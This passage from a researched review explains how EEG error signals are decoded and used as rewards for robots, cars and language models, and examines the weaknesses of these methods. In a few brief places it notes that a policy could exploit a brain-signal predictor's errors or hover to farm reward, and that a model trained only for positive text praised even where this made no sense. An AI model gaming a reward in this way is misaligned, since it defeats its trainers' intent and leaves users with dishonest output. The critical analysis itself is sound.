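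Studies using brain scans, scalp voltages or electrodes inside the brain mostly trace the negative dip to the anterior cingulate cortex. This region is part of the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surfaces where the two halves of the brain face each other. Decoders therefore rely heavily on a few electrodes along the midline of the scalp.

Someone who presses the wrong button usually knows which one they meant to press, so the brain can compare the two almost at once. But someone watching a robot first has to see what it did and work out what it should have done. Watchers also tend to produce smaller ErrPs than people who control the device, and the response is larger when people are more engaged in the task. Paid raters reading chatbot answers are watching too, and they will probably be bored after the first hour, so their ErrPs may be small.

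### From a recording to a probability

A single ErrP has an amplitude of a few microvolts and, like the P300, usually becomes clear only in an average of many trials. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) illustrates the response with an average of 185 trials from one person. However, a decoder that gives feedback on each action has to detect the ErrP from one trial.

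In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026), Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, including Thorsten Zander of Zander Labs, built a decoder to detect whether a person agrees with what a machine has just done. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), Kim, Shin and Lee used recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes.

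Engineers begin with calibration trials, in which the wearer watches events that the engineers can label as right or wrong. Mihić Zidar and colleagues showed each person a cursor jumping between points on a four-by-four grid with a marked target. They labelled a jump correct if its direction was within 45 degrees of the direction of the target, and incorrect if it was more than 90 degrees off. This gave them about 86 jumps of each kind per person.

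They then filter the recording. The ErrP is a fairly slow wave, so Kim and colleagues kept only frequencies between 1 and 20 cycles per second. Filtering removes slow drift in the electrodes, hum from the mains supply and much of the electrical noise from muscles.

This step doesn't remove blinks and eye movements, because they are also slow, and they can be much larger than the brain's signal. Researchers often remove them with independent component analysis, which separates the mixed signals recorded at the electrodes into their sources. Mihić Zidar and colleagues used a program to label each source as brain, eye, muscle or something else, then removed the non-brain sources and reconstructed the recording from the rest.

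A poorly designed experiment could also train the decoder to detect eye movements instead of error responses. If wrong movements always went left, for example, the wearer's eyes would follow them left. Careful researchers balance the directions to prevent this, and in the studies that Chavarriaga and colleagues reviewed, eye movements had little influence on the signals used for decoding. Eye movements would be harder to separate from judgments during reading, because a reader's eyes jump several times a second and often return to a phrase that seems odd.

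Next, software extracts the recording around each event. Kim and colleagues used two-second segments. Mihić Zidar and colleagues used the period from 200 to 650 milliseconds after each jump and averaged the voltage within each of nine 50-millisecond windows. With 64 electrodes, that gives up to 576 numbers per jump.

A classifier turns these numbers into a score. The simplest widely used kind, linear discriminant analysis, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

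score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the voltages, and the calibration trials determine the weights w and the constant b. With 576 weights and only about 170 examples, the classifier can easily fit noise, so engineers add a constraint, called regularisation, that discourages extreme weights. Kim and colleagues used a small neural network instead. Chavarriaga's group found that different classifiers performed about equally well, and thought that differences between people probably explained most of the variation between studies.

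The last step converts the score into a probability of error, p, for instance with

p = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

This is the curve that reward models use for preferences, so a score of 2 again gives about 88%. Kim and colleagues used 1 − p as the reward for a simulated robot, so an action with an 88% chance of being an error received a reward of 0.12.

The probability also depends on how common errors were during calibration. If errors made up 20% of calibration trials but occur in only 2% of the answers the wearer later reads, the decoder will overestimate the chance of an error unless engineers correct for the difference.

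### How often decoders are right

Chavarriaga and colleagues put typical accuracy for a single event at about 80%, though some systems do better. In *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012) had 11 people spell words with a brain-controlled keyboard while a decoder looked for error responses to the keyboard's choices. The decoder was right 89.1% of the time, and cancelling the apparent mistakes raised spelling speed by 49% on average.

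| Situation | People | Accuracy on single events | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own slips in a fast visual task | 7 | 91% | Chavarriaga and colleagues |
| Wrong choices by a brain-controlled keyboard | 11 | 89% | Schmidt and colleagues |
| Wrong moves by a brain-controlled cursor | 5 | About 80% | Chavarriaga and colleagues |
| Watching a robot | 12 | Mostly 70–90%, some barely above chance | Kim and colleagues |
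| Watching a cursor jump on a grid | 2 | 67% and 64% | Mihić Zidar and colleagues |
| Own typing mistakes | 9 | Sensitivity 69%, false positive rate 48% | Chavarriaga and colleagues |

As in polygraph screening, accuracy can be misleadingly high when the thing to be detected is rare. In many experiments, about 20% of events are errors, so a program that always answered "correct" would score 80%. Having few errors to train on also biases decoders, and many recognise correct events better than errors. In one study of a cursor that people felt as vibrations on the skin, the decoder identified about 70% of correct events but only about half of the errors.

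The typing study had an extreme version of this problem. Its participants mistyped between 0.4% and 3.6% of the keys, which left very few examples of an error response, and the decoder flagged nearly half of the correct keystrokes as mistakes. A good chatbot would cause the same problem because it would make too few errors to calibrate a decoder. Engineers would have to insert mistakes, and readers might react differently to these than to natural ones.

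Most of these figures also come from simple tasks in quiet rooms. Accuracy tends to fall in more complex tasks. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) write that it is poorly understood how outside conditions affect detection, especially when people do two things at once.

### Errors without a clear moment

All of the decoders in the table look for a pattern at a fixed delay after a known event, which works when a cursor jumps or a letter appears. The method was also well suited to the game-playing program in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), because the program made one move every 1.5 seconds while five people silently watched.

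When a robot arm drifts smoothly towards the wrong cup, there is no single moment when the error becomes visible, and one watcher may notice it half a second after another. The ErrP's negative peak and the positive peak after it are only about 70 milliseconds apart, so misjudging the starting time by that much puts one peak where the decoder expects the other.

To work around this, some engineers add a discrete event to a continuous task, such as a collision in a driving game, and decode the reaction to that event. Others measure the strength of slow rhythms, which depends less on exact timing than the shape of the wave does. In a continuous task, electrodes on the surface of the brain detected errors with good accuracy when researchers allowed the timing to be off by several hundred milliseconds. Scalp electrodes pick up a weaker signal and have produced poorer results.

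Mihić Zidar and colleagues tried the most direct approach and ran their grid decoder continuously, 50 times a second. They first tested it on the recordings it was trained on. Its output should have stayed near zero between jumps and moved up or down after each one, but it fluctuated constantly. This makes sense because the decoder was trained only to distinguish good jumps from bad ones, without examples of brain activity when nothing had happened, so it treated every moment as a jump. The researchers also ran it while participants talked with an AI system, but they did not analyse those results statistically because of the fluctuation.

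Their decoder for mental workload transferred better. Workload lasts for many seconds, so the decoder doesn't need a precise starting point. During a spoken spelling contest with increasingly difficult words, its output rose over the ten rounds for both participants, though the trend was statistically significant for only one. But high workload could mean either that an answer is bad or that its subject is difficult.

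Long texts combine several of these problems. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty in its second sentence, and its fifth sentence mentions a signatory who had died before that year. A reader might notice the mistake at the year, at the name, or while thinking back over the whole answer. Eye tracking would not settle which, because readers may look at one word while reacting to another. And if an answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous side effect, there is no word for an error response to follow.

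### Bad news or just news

In calibration trials, wrong events are usually also surprising, so a decoder can succeed by detecting either the error or the surprise. The difference would matter a great deal in training, because a reader may be startled by a correct answer, such as that a day on Venus lasts longer than its year, or feel no surprise at a wrong one after learning to expect nonsense from a chatbot.

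Researchers describe the issue in terms of prediction errors:

prediction error = value of the outcome − value the person expected

A person who expects to win 7 euros and wins 4 has a prediction error of −3. If they expect 4 and win 7, the error is +3. A brain signal that tracks the signed error differs between bad and good surprises. A signal that tracks only the size of the error is the same in both cases, so it measures surprise, which researchers also call salience.

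An influential 2002 theory, supported by a good deal of evidence, holds that the FRN reflects the signed prediction error. According to *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, the FRN grows as outcomes get worse than expected and shrinks as they get better. *Links Between Altered Feedback Learning and Symptoms of Depression*, a 2026 study, also found a more negative FRN after negative feedback than after positive, whether the feedback was immediate or delayed.

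Other experiments, which included unpleasant outcomes, contradict the theory. In *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error*, Huang and Yu (2014) compared the FRN when an outcome arrived and when it failed to arrive. The FRN was more negative when people missed a gain, as the theory predicts, but also when they escaped a loss, which is good news. They concluded that the FRN tracks whether there was more or less of something than expected. In *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016) used money and electric shocks and, as the title indicates, also favour salience.

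The FRN can also reflect both qualities at once. *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* found that the FRN was larger after "wrong" than after "correct", and larger after unexpected than after expected feedback. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was 0.58 for wrong versus correct feedback and 0.27 for unexpected versus expected feedback.

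The most useful evidence comes from Sambrook and Goslin's *A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs*, which combined waveforms from many experiments. It found that the FRN behaved like a signed prediction error, but much of the rest of the waveform responded strongly to how large or how unlikely the outcome was, which points to salience. The FRN peaks between about 230 and 330 milliseconds after feedback, while the grid decoder used everything from 200 to 650, so it could have relied largely on surprise. We can't tell from its accuracy which signal it used, because signed prediction error and surprise would both give the right answer on the grid.

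Engineers have tested whether ErrPs only reflect the rarity of errors by making errors common. In two experiments with error rates of 50% and 40%, ErrPs still appeared and looked much the same but were smaller. Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that rarity influences the response without fully explaining it. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Jessup, Busemeyer and Brown in which the usual effect of errors on the anterior cingulate cortex reversed when errors were likely. If that happened during training, a correct answer from an unreliable model could produce a stronger reaction than a wrong one.

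Even the milder effect would complicate the reward. A model makes many mistakes early in training and fewer later, so the same mistake would receive a smaller penalty at the start than at the end. Raters who had worked with different models would also respond differently to the same answer.

The plan for testing agreement in conversation shows how easily the two qualities can be confused. Mihić Zidar and colleagues had the AI system speak sentences whose last word was more or less predictable, and classed the unpredictable endings as low agreement. One sentence says that before cooking, a woman had to clean the grease, though most people would expect the last word to be "stove". Nothing is wrong with this ending, but a reward that penalised endings like it would teach a chatbot to be predictable.

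### Slips that people do not notice

If an ErrP appears only when the wearer notices a mistake, it could speed up feedback or reveal a doubt that the wearer didn't bother to report, but it could not reveal errors that the wearer missed. Detecting those would require the brain to register errors without the wearer's awareness.

Early experiments suggested that the brain responds to people's own slips even when they don't notice them. Participants pressed an extra button whenever they thought they had made a mistake, and researchers compared the slips they reported with those they didn't. *Error awareness and the insula* recounts that the ERN seemed to follow every error, noticed or not, while the Pe followed only the noticed ones. Later experiments with faint or masked images weakened that conclusion, because the ERN was smaller when people were less likely to notice the slip. But *Neural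 and behavioral traces of error awareness* lists a number of other studies that found no relationship between the ERN and awareness. An early response to unnoticed slips therefore remains plausible but disputed, while the Pe is more consistently linked to awareness.

Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*, point out that all of this research depends on participants' own reports to decide which errors were unnoticed. A participant who only vaguely suspects an error may not press the button, so some apparently unconscious responses could come from errors that people half noticed.

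*Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result, which suggests that the ERN requires knowing what the right response would have been. Participants responded to the middle letter in a row of seven while ignoring the letters on either side, which always called for a wrong response. In a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. Participants who responded to the side letters in these trials could know that they had made an error without knowing the right response. Most participants could report such errors, and their brains produced a Pe but no ERN.

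This fits the theories in which the ERN comes from comparing what a person did with what they should have done. Without a correct response to compare with, nothing triggers it. Unlike a typist who hits the wrong key but knows the right one, raters who read a false claim about something they never learned, such as the date of a treaty, have no correct answer in mind. The ERN, the one component that might survive without awareness, would therefore probably be missing too.

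### Fakes that fool the viewer

Visual fakes could be different, because an image may contain clues that the eye picks up but the viewer doesn't use. *Are you for real?* (Moshel, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) tested this with photographs of faces and faces generated by AI. 22 people saw the images at five per second while their EEG was recorded. The viewers were asked only to watch for a dot to turn red, and learned afterwards that half the images were fake. A decoder trained on the recordings was then tested on classifying faces that were not in its training data.

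For the more realistic fakes, decoding accuracy peaked at 52.1% about 200 milliseconds after the face appeared, compared with 50% for chance. A separate group of online participants saw each face for a fifth of a second and judged whether it was real. They judged 63% of the realistic fakes to be fake, but also 69% of the real photographs, so they were right about 47% of the time overall.

Classifications based on the brain recordings were therefore slightly more accurate than the viewers' answers, but the comparison is uneven because the two results came from different people, and those wearing the EEG caps saw every image many times. The title of the University of Sydney's press release, *your brain is better at busting deepfakes than you* (2022), overstates this result, although the university also cautioned that the finding might never lead to a foolproof detector.

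It is also uncertain what the decoder detected. Moshel and colleagues checked whether it was most accurate on the faces that people judged most accurately. They found this link for crude fakes, so the brain may have used the same information to judge them, but they found no link for realistic fakes. With those, the visual system may have responded to a difference in the images, as it would to a difference in lighting, without the brain treating one set as fake. The decoder could separate the two sets only because researchers had labeled the faces as real or fake in its training data.

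Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, found larger average differences. In 26 people, a positive wave between 250 and 350 milliseconds measured 5.55 microvolts for AI faces and 4.91 for real ones. A separate group had recognised only 33% of the AI faces as artificial, and the researchers conclude that the brain remains sensitive to a face's artificial origin. But other participants had rated the AI faces as more attractive, at 3.12 against 2.31 on a five-point scale, and as more familiar. The researchers link the stronger responses to beauty and familiarity, and either could produce the difference even if the brain did not detect that the faces were artificial. A decoder that treated the larger response as approval would favour the AI faces over the real ones.

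What people believe about a face can change their brain's response to it, even when the belief is false. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) showed people real faces and told them that some were fake. Smiles seemed less positive to participants when they were labelled as fake, and the brain's responses to them also differed.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about lies. In *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2014), ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney showed participants videos of suspects, some of whom were lying. Participants did no better than chance when asked who was lying, but liars' faces seemed to speed up their responses to words about deception. The researchers took this to mean that people can detect lies without knowing it. In *No Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2015), Franz and von Luxburg argued that a reliable difference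 between two averages isn't necessarily enough to classify individual cases, and that the reaction times identified liars no better than the direct answers did.

The statistical point applies to brain signals too. For two equally common groups whose bell-shaped scores differ by an effect size of d, the best possible cutoff classifies

share correct = Φ(d / 2)

of the cases correctly, where d and Φ have the same meaning as in the P300 comparison. A difference of 0.1 can be highly significant in a large experiment, yet it gives an accuracy of only 52%. Moshel and colleagues avoided the mistake that Franz and von Luxburg describe, because they reported how well their decoder classified new faces. The figure was simply very low.

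A faint signal could still become useful if developers combined recordings from many people. If decoding each viewer's recording were 52.1% accurate and the errors were independent, averaging the scores of 100 viewers would raise accuracy to about 70%. The errors would probably not be independent, though, since a face that looks unusually natural to one person tends to look natural to others. Software that examines the image directly would also be far cheaper than recording EEG from 100 people.

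### False sentences from an AI

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of what a rater would do, in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*. They showed 27 people a picture for six seconds, followed by a one-sentence AI-written description. In half of the 120 trials, the sentence contained something false, such as an object that wasn't there or the wrong number of people. The words appeared one at a time for 750 milliseconds each, which solves the timing problem but limits reading to 80 words a minute. After each sentence, participants said whether it matched the picture, and they were right 84% of the time.

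When participants recognised a false sentence, the false word produced stronger responses than ordinary words at several stages. These included the N400, a negative wave that grows when a word fits its context poorly, and a late positive wave that researchers associate with rereading or rethinking a sentence. The pattern is broader than the classic ErrP, so a decoder calibrated on a jumping cursor might not detect it. A decoder trained on the participants' own data reached an accuracy index of up to 0.94 for single words, much better than most results for robots and cursors. Some of that accuracy may come from the task, because the false word was the mismatch participants were searching for.

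For false words that people missed, the index was between 0.49 and 0.53, about what guessing would give. Zhu and colleagues conclude that EEG can reliably reveal false content only when the reader recognises it. If they are right, EEG adds no information about the errors that ratings also miss.

This conclusion rests on little data. Participants recognised between 86% and 91% of the false sentences, depending on the type of mistake, so a typical person missed only about seven of the 60, which is very few for training a decoder. The decoder also did no better than chance at distinguishing noticed words from missed ones. If missed words had produced the same brain activity as true words, it should have done this almost as well as it distinguished noticed words from true ones. It more likely had too few missed words to learn from.

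The N400 results are similarly unclear. The N400 did not differ significantly between noticed and missed false words, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers may have registered the conflict subconsciously even when they answered wrongly. But it also did not differ significantly between missed false words and true words, so the results don't show which group the missed words resemble.

One difference between noticed and missed words appeared 50 to 120 milliseconds after the word did, before a reader has normally worked out what a word means. This difference may reflect how alert readers already were. In that case, the recording could help identify ratings that a tired reader gave without much attention, even if it contained no trace of the error. Testing whether the signal reflects alertness or a response to the error would take harder sentences that fool readers about half the time,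 so that each person misses dozens of false words instead of seven.

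## How decoded signals have been used to train or steer AI

A signal that reflects only the mistakes a person noticed can still be useful, because many learning systems get very little feedback. Researchers have added decoded brain signals to the training of game-playing programs, robot arms, simulated cars and a small language model, and have used them to steer image generators. Most of these experiments report an improvement, but it is harder to tell how much of it came from the brain signals, partly because in most of the experiments nobody watched the system that was learning.

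### From a probability to a reward

A robot that learns by trial and error repeats the actions that tend to bring it reward. If the only reward comes when it completes the task, it may fail thousands of times without any hint of what to change. Engineers call this a sparse reward. A decoder can fill the gaps by scoring every action, and researchers usually add its score to the reward from the task:

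total reward = task reward + α × signal reward

The weight α sets how much the signal counts. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, calculate the signal reward as

signal reward = 0.5 − p

where p is again the decoder's estimated probability of an error. When the decoder has no idea, p is 0.5 and the signal adds nothing. With a weight of 0.3, an action that is 90% likely to be an error costs the robot 0.12 points, and one that is 10% likely to be an error earns it 0.12.

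The earlier robot study by Kim and colleagues used a reward of 1 − p, which is never negative. The two formulas differ by a constant half point per step. If every attempt lasts equally long, the constant does not change which behaviour receives the most reward. If an attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds, the constant discourages success, because the robot loses the rewards it would have received by continuing.

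Subtracting the error probability from 0.5 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At a weight of 0.3, an arm that hovers harmlessly, with a 20% error probability at each step, would receive 0.09 points per step, or 90 points over 1,000 steps. Whether it would score higher by hovering than by finishing the task depends on the size of the reward for success.

Engineers can also change the weight during training. In the maze experiments by Xu and colleagues, the weight was

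3 × e^(−n/80)

where n is the number of games the program had played. The weight starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and is only 0.15 after 240. The brain signal therefore guides the program's early exploration, while the game's own score determines how it ends up playing. This limits the lasting harm from a bad decoder, but it requires a task with a trustworthy score of its own. A maze has one, while a chatbot that gives advice does not.

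The signal reward can also combine several sensors. For example, a social robot could use skin conductance to estimate how strongly a person reacts and facial expression to estimate whether the reaction is pleasant. If arousal runs from 0 to 1 and expression from −1 for a strong frown to 1 for a smile, multiplying them gives a reward of −0.8 for a strong frown at an arousal of 0.8. But a nervous smile would also produce a positive reward, as if the person were delighted. DQN-TAMER, an earlier system that Xu and colleagues describe, used facial expressions alone as feedback.

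### Donoso's objective for language models

Donoso writes the proposed extra reward for RLHF in the same form. Training would adjust the policy to maximise the average, over many requests x and answers y, of

r(x, y) + α × B(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The first term, r(x, y), is the ordinary reward model's score. B(x, y) is a single number that represents how much a person's brain values the answer, and α is its weight. The last term, weighted by β, is RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. The current policy gives the answer with probability π(y | x), and the reference model gives it with probability π_ref(y | x). The logarithm of their ratio grows as the policy's probability rises relative to the reference model's.

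Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.8, but the brain signal is −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. If α, the weight on the brain signal, is 0.1, A still leads by 1.95 to 1.85. If α is 0.4, B leads by 2.0 to 1.8. The order changes at 0.2, so whoever sets α decides when a decoded reaction can outweigh a stated preference.

The penalty for drift could then limit how far the policy shifts toward B. If the policy had become eight times as likely as the reference model to give answer B, the logarithm of that ratio would be about 2.08. With β at 0.1, the penalty would subtract 0.21 points and lower B's score to 1.79, just below A's if the policy's probability of giving A had not changed. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so it limits a real improvement as much as a trick that raises the brain signal.

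Donoso would take the brain signal from regions such as the ventral striatum, which researchers have linked to expected rewards, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which they have linked to the value people place on things. The proposal depends on turning activity there into one normalised number per answer, and it assumes that this step works.

A second formula covers step-by-step reasoning. People would work through problems while a scanner recorded them, and training would subtract a signal that marks a reasoning step as unreliable. If nearly every possible next step received a large penalty, the model could go back and try another route. Donoso tested neither formula.

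### Measured, predicted and replayed signals

In Donoso's formula, B(x, y) can be either a measurement taken from a person who has just read the answer or the output of a neural predictor. Both enter the formula in the same way, although the predictor would supply nearly all the values during training.

A predictor can only apply patterns from earlier recordings, so it can miss reactions that a new measurement could capture, such as a reader's unexpected doubt about an answer. If a model starts making a kind of mistake that nobody saw during the recording sessions, the predictor will still score the answer, but without having been trained on any reaction to that kind of mistake. A policy could also learn to exploit the predictor's errors, a risk that Donoso's discussion of overfitting to small datasets doesn't address.

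Predicting physiological signals is attractive because it costs less than recording them. Donoso cites a study that used synthetic fMRI data to guide a vision model without scanning anyone new. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) mention a reward model for language that learned from artificially generated eye movements.

Some experiments use replayed signals, which are real recordings of people reacting to something other than the system being trained. Replay lets researchers run thousands of training steps without tiring a volunteer. But a recording can't include a volunteer's opinion of an action they never saw.

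In 2020, Xu and colleagues came fairly close to training a program with live feedback. The program learned to cross a 10-by-10 maze where the game gave a reward only at the end. In the simplest version, the program lost points whenever the decoder detected an error response to one of its moves. It needed about 2,070 judgments, averaged across the five people watching, before it could win consistently.

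In a version that needed fewer human judgments, people watched 20 maze runs before training began. A search program generated these runs by balancing moves that had worked well against moves it had rarely tried. The researchers used the decoded brain responses to build a reward function, which then replaced the watchers during training. This version required about 506 judgments, 76% fewer, and the program being trained learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without any brain signal.

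The simplest version needed 2,070 judgments, which would take about 52 minutes at one move every 1.5 seconds. Each person spent less than 15 minutes on a game, so this version must have reused recorded responses, at least in part. The more efficient version needed 506 judgments, which take less than 13 minutes and so fit into a real session, but the people in that session watched the search program's runs rather than the learner's.

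The decoder still depended on moves that researchers had labelled as right or wrong. To avoid labelling moves in the maze, they tried a decoder trained on a simpler game, in which a cart catches a falling egg and the right move is obvious. Its accuracy index in the maze was 0.81, compared with 0.89 for decoders trained on the maze itself. Engineers may therefore be able to decode reactions to a new task without first knowing the right answers, at least when the two tasks are as similar as these.

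Xu and colleagues also compared the decoder with asking people directly. Online workers pressed one key for a right move and another for a wrong one. At the same pace of 1.5 seconds per move, they correctly labelled 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones, excluding workers who skipped more than half of the moves. The decoder correctly labelled 70% of right moves and 73% of wrong ones in maze recordings from 12 people.

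The decoder did much better on mistakes than the online workers, who caught just 22% of them. But the workers were anonymous, while the decoder's signals came from volunteers in a laboratory. The moves were also only half a second apart, and most of the workers thought they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds, or longer, to label every move correctly. Brain signals may well beat a keyboard when decisions arrive that fast, but someone who has spent a minute reading a chatbot's answer can easily spare another second to press a key.

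### What the robot arms learned from

Both robot studies by Kim and colleagues used replayed EEG recordings. A simulated arm had to move an object to a goal without hitting obstacles on a cluttered table. The recordings came from 12 people who had watched a different, physical robot, and the decoders were trained on labels showing whether that robot had made an error.

In the earlier study, the arm had to move a red can past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. With only the sparse task reward, the arm never succeeded in the last third of training. Kim and colleagues report that adding the EEG term raised the success rate to 0.39. A hand-written reward for staying close to an ideal path gave 0.54. The engineers who wrote that reward already knew the path, so 0.54 is a rough ceiling.

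The later study used a longer training period and varied the weight of the signal. The table shows its averages, each followed by the reported spread.

| Weight of the signal | Success rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
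| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The arm succeeded most often at a signal weight of 0.3, and at 0.5 it succeeded less often than with no signal. Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious, which would explain why it also had the fewest collisions at 0.5. An arm that earns points for inoffensive movement would also succeed less often and have fewer collisions. They conclude that small and moderate weights reduce collisions, but of the four weights below 0.5, only 0.3 led to fewer collisions than no signal.

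The spreads are larger than most of the averages, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs behind each figure, which the paper doesn't give for this table. If the spreads are standard deviations and each figure covers 60 independent runs, the gain from 0.22 to 0.37 is about twice its standard error, which would be fairly good evidence. With five runs each, the gain is a little over half its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Choosing the best of five weights also inflates the result.

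The best weight in the earlier study was 0.7, the highest that Kim and colleagues tried there. The tasks and training lengths differed, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they offer little guidance on what weight to choose for a new task.

A more basic problem is how a recording of someone watching one robot could provide feedback on another robot's actions. Perhaps the software selected a recording of an error response whenever the simulated arm made an error. In that case, the simulator had already classified the action, and the EEG only added noise to that classification. Or perhaps the software played the recordings in their original order. Then the scores were unrelated to the arm's actions, and any benefit came from something else, such as random rewards that made the arm explore more widely.

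Kim and colleagues describe the recordings as streamed in sequence and aligned in time, but this leaves unclear how they matched recordings to actions. A run with the same recordings in shuffled order would help, because a useful signal should lose its benefit when it no longer matches the action it scores. Neither study reports such a run. They do show that an arm can learn even when its reward has the statistical properties of decoded EEG.

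### What the recording adds to the content

Harada and Oseki ran the most informative control in this group of experiments. They wanted to train a language model to write positive film reviews, using the brain activity of people who had only read reviews. They used an existing dataset of EEG and eye movements from 12 people who read roughly 400 sentences from reviews, already labelled positive, neutral or negative.

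The researchers paired sentences, counting a positive one as better than a neutral or negative one. Their decoder, a version of the language model Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, received the text and 840 EEG measurements for each word, recorded while the reader looked at it. The decoder learned to score the better sentence higher, using the same mathematics that reward models use for human choices. They tested it on sentences outside its training data.

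| Input to the decoder | Accuracy, base Llama 3 | Accuracy, instruction-tuned Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Most of the accuracy came from the words. Adding EEG to the base model reduced its errors by about one sixth. Adding random numbers instead made the decoder worse, so not just any extra input would have helped.

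The comparison with random numbers doesn't show that the useful part of the EEG was a judgment about the review. Real recordings can vary with a word's length, its familiarity or how long the reader looked at it, while random numbers are unrelated to all of these. Stricter controls would have been recordings from the same readers reassigned to the wrong sentences, or the eye movements alone, which are much cheaper to collect.

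The result is also harder to interpret because the readers were trying to work out the sentiment of each sentence, so their brain activity may have reflected the answer the decoder had to predict. Nobody asked whether they liked the sentence or found the review useful, and a reader can recognise praise for a film while thinking the review is worthless.

Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, an older language model with 774 million parameters, through direct preference optimisation. This method needs no separate reward model. It uses pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model.

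For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model on the same 506 pairs, using preferences from human ratings or from the text-only decoder. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged which copy wrote more positive reviews. The copy trained on EEG did about as well as the others or slightly better, so the EEG decoder's 3.6-point gain made little visible difference to the finished model.

With more training data, the model became positive even where it made no sense. When given the start of a sentence asking whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film on its subject, the trained model produced "Absolutely!" and began to praise a game. The model was rewarded only for positive text, so this counts as a success in the experiment, but it wouldn't for someone who wanted an honest review.

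Harada and Oseki present their method as a way to avoid explicit labels. Their decoder first had to learn from labelled sentences, but later readers would not have to rate anything. How much labelling this avoids depends on how many new texts the decoder can score before it needs more labels, which can't be determined from a dataset of 400 sentences. Someone also has to read each new text while wearing an EEG cap, and that person could give a rating in a second or two.

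### Predicting a driver's reaction from the road

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a brain-based reward that did not use people's ratings. They recorded EEG from drivers in a virtual-reality simulator and included 20 of the 32 people they recruited. The others had motion sickness or were not engaged enough in the task. In the main scenario, each driver followed a car that braked without warning.

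The drivers' brains produced a P300 about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the car ahead braked. It was larger when they had to brake themselves than when an AI system did it for them. The researchers split the recordings at 1.7 microvolts into equal groups of strong and weak responses. They then trained a small neural network to predict the group from simplified images of the road, and it was right 82% of the time.

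A simulated car then learned to drive with that prediction as part of its reward. At each step it lost up to one point, depending on the network's estimate of how likely a strong brain response was. It also lost 100 points for a collision and one point for standing almost still, and it earned a reward for keeping a sensible distance. No driver wore sensors while the car was learning.

The comparisons were broader than in most of the other experiments. In the braking scenario, the car with the predicted brain signal had a driving score of 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for a car trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and 66 for one trained with RLHF. In a left-turn scenario, the scores were 57, 45 and 49, in the same order. Each score is an average across five trained models.

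In the braking scenario, the brain-based method has a large advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. Its 13-point advantage over RLHF is much less certain, because the spreads were 31 for the brain-based method and 39 for RLHF. If these spreads are standard deviations across the five models, the difference is about 0.6 of its standard error. The RLHF version also relied on three people, who spent about ten hours comparing 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, so the two methods differed in the amount and kind of human data as well as its source.

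The predictor receives only images of the road, so all its information about a particular moment comes from those images. The recordings helped establish, in general, which scenes to penalise. This could be valuable, since drivers may react to subtle signs of danger that an engineer would not think to include.

But the drivers' strongest responses came when the car ahead braked and they had to react, and braking is already available as data from the simulator. A network trained on that data to recognise when the car ahead is braking, or to estimate the time until a collision, might have improved the driving just as much. Zhuang and colleagues compare their reward with several other training methods, but not with a hazard detector of this kind. Without that comparison, the benefit could come from information about danger that the simulator could have supplied without brain signals.

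Their reward also penalizes a strong P300. This is reasonable for driving, where a sudden demand on the driver usually means trouble. It would be a poor rule for a chatbot, because correct answers can also surprise people.

### Steering image generators with a stop signal

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to everyday use of generative AI. It used EEG to decide when an image generator should try again, without changing any model. The work was intended for people with speech or movement impairments, but the participants were healthy.

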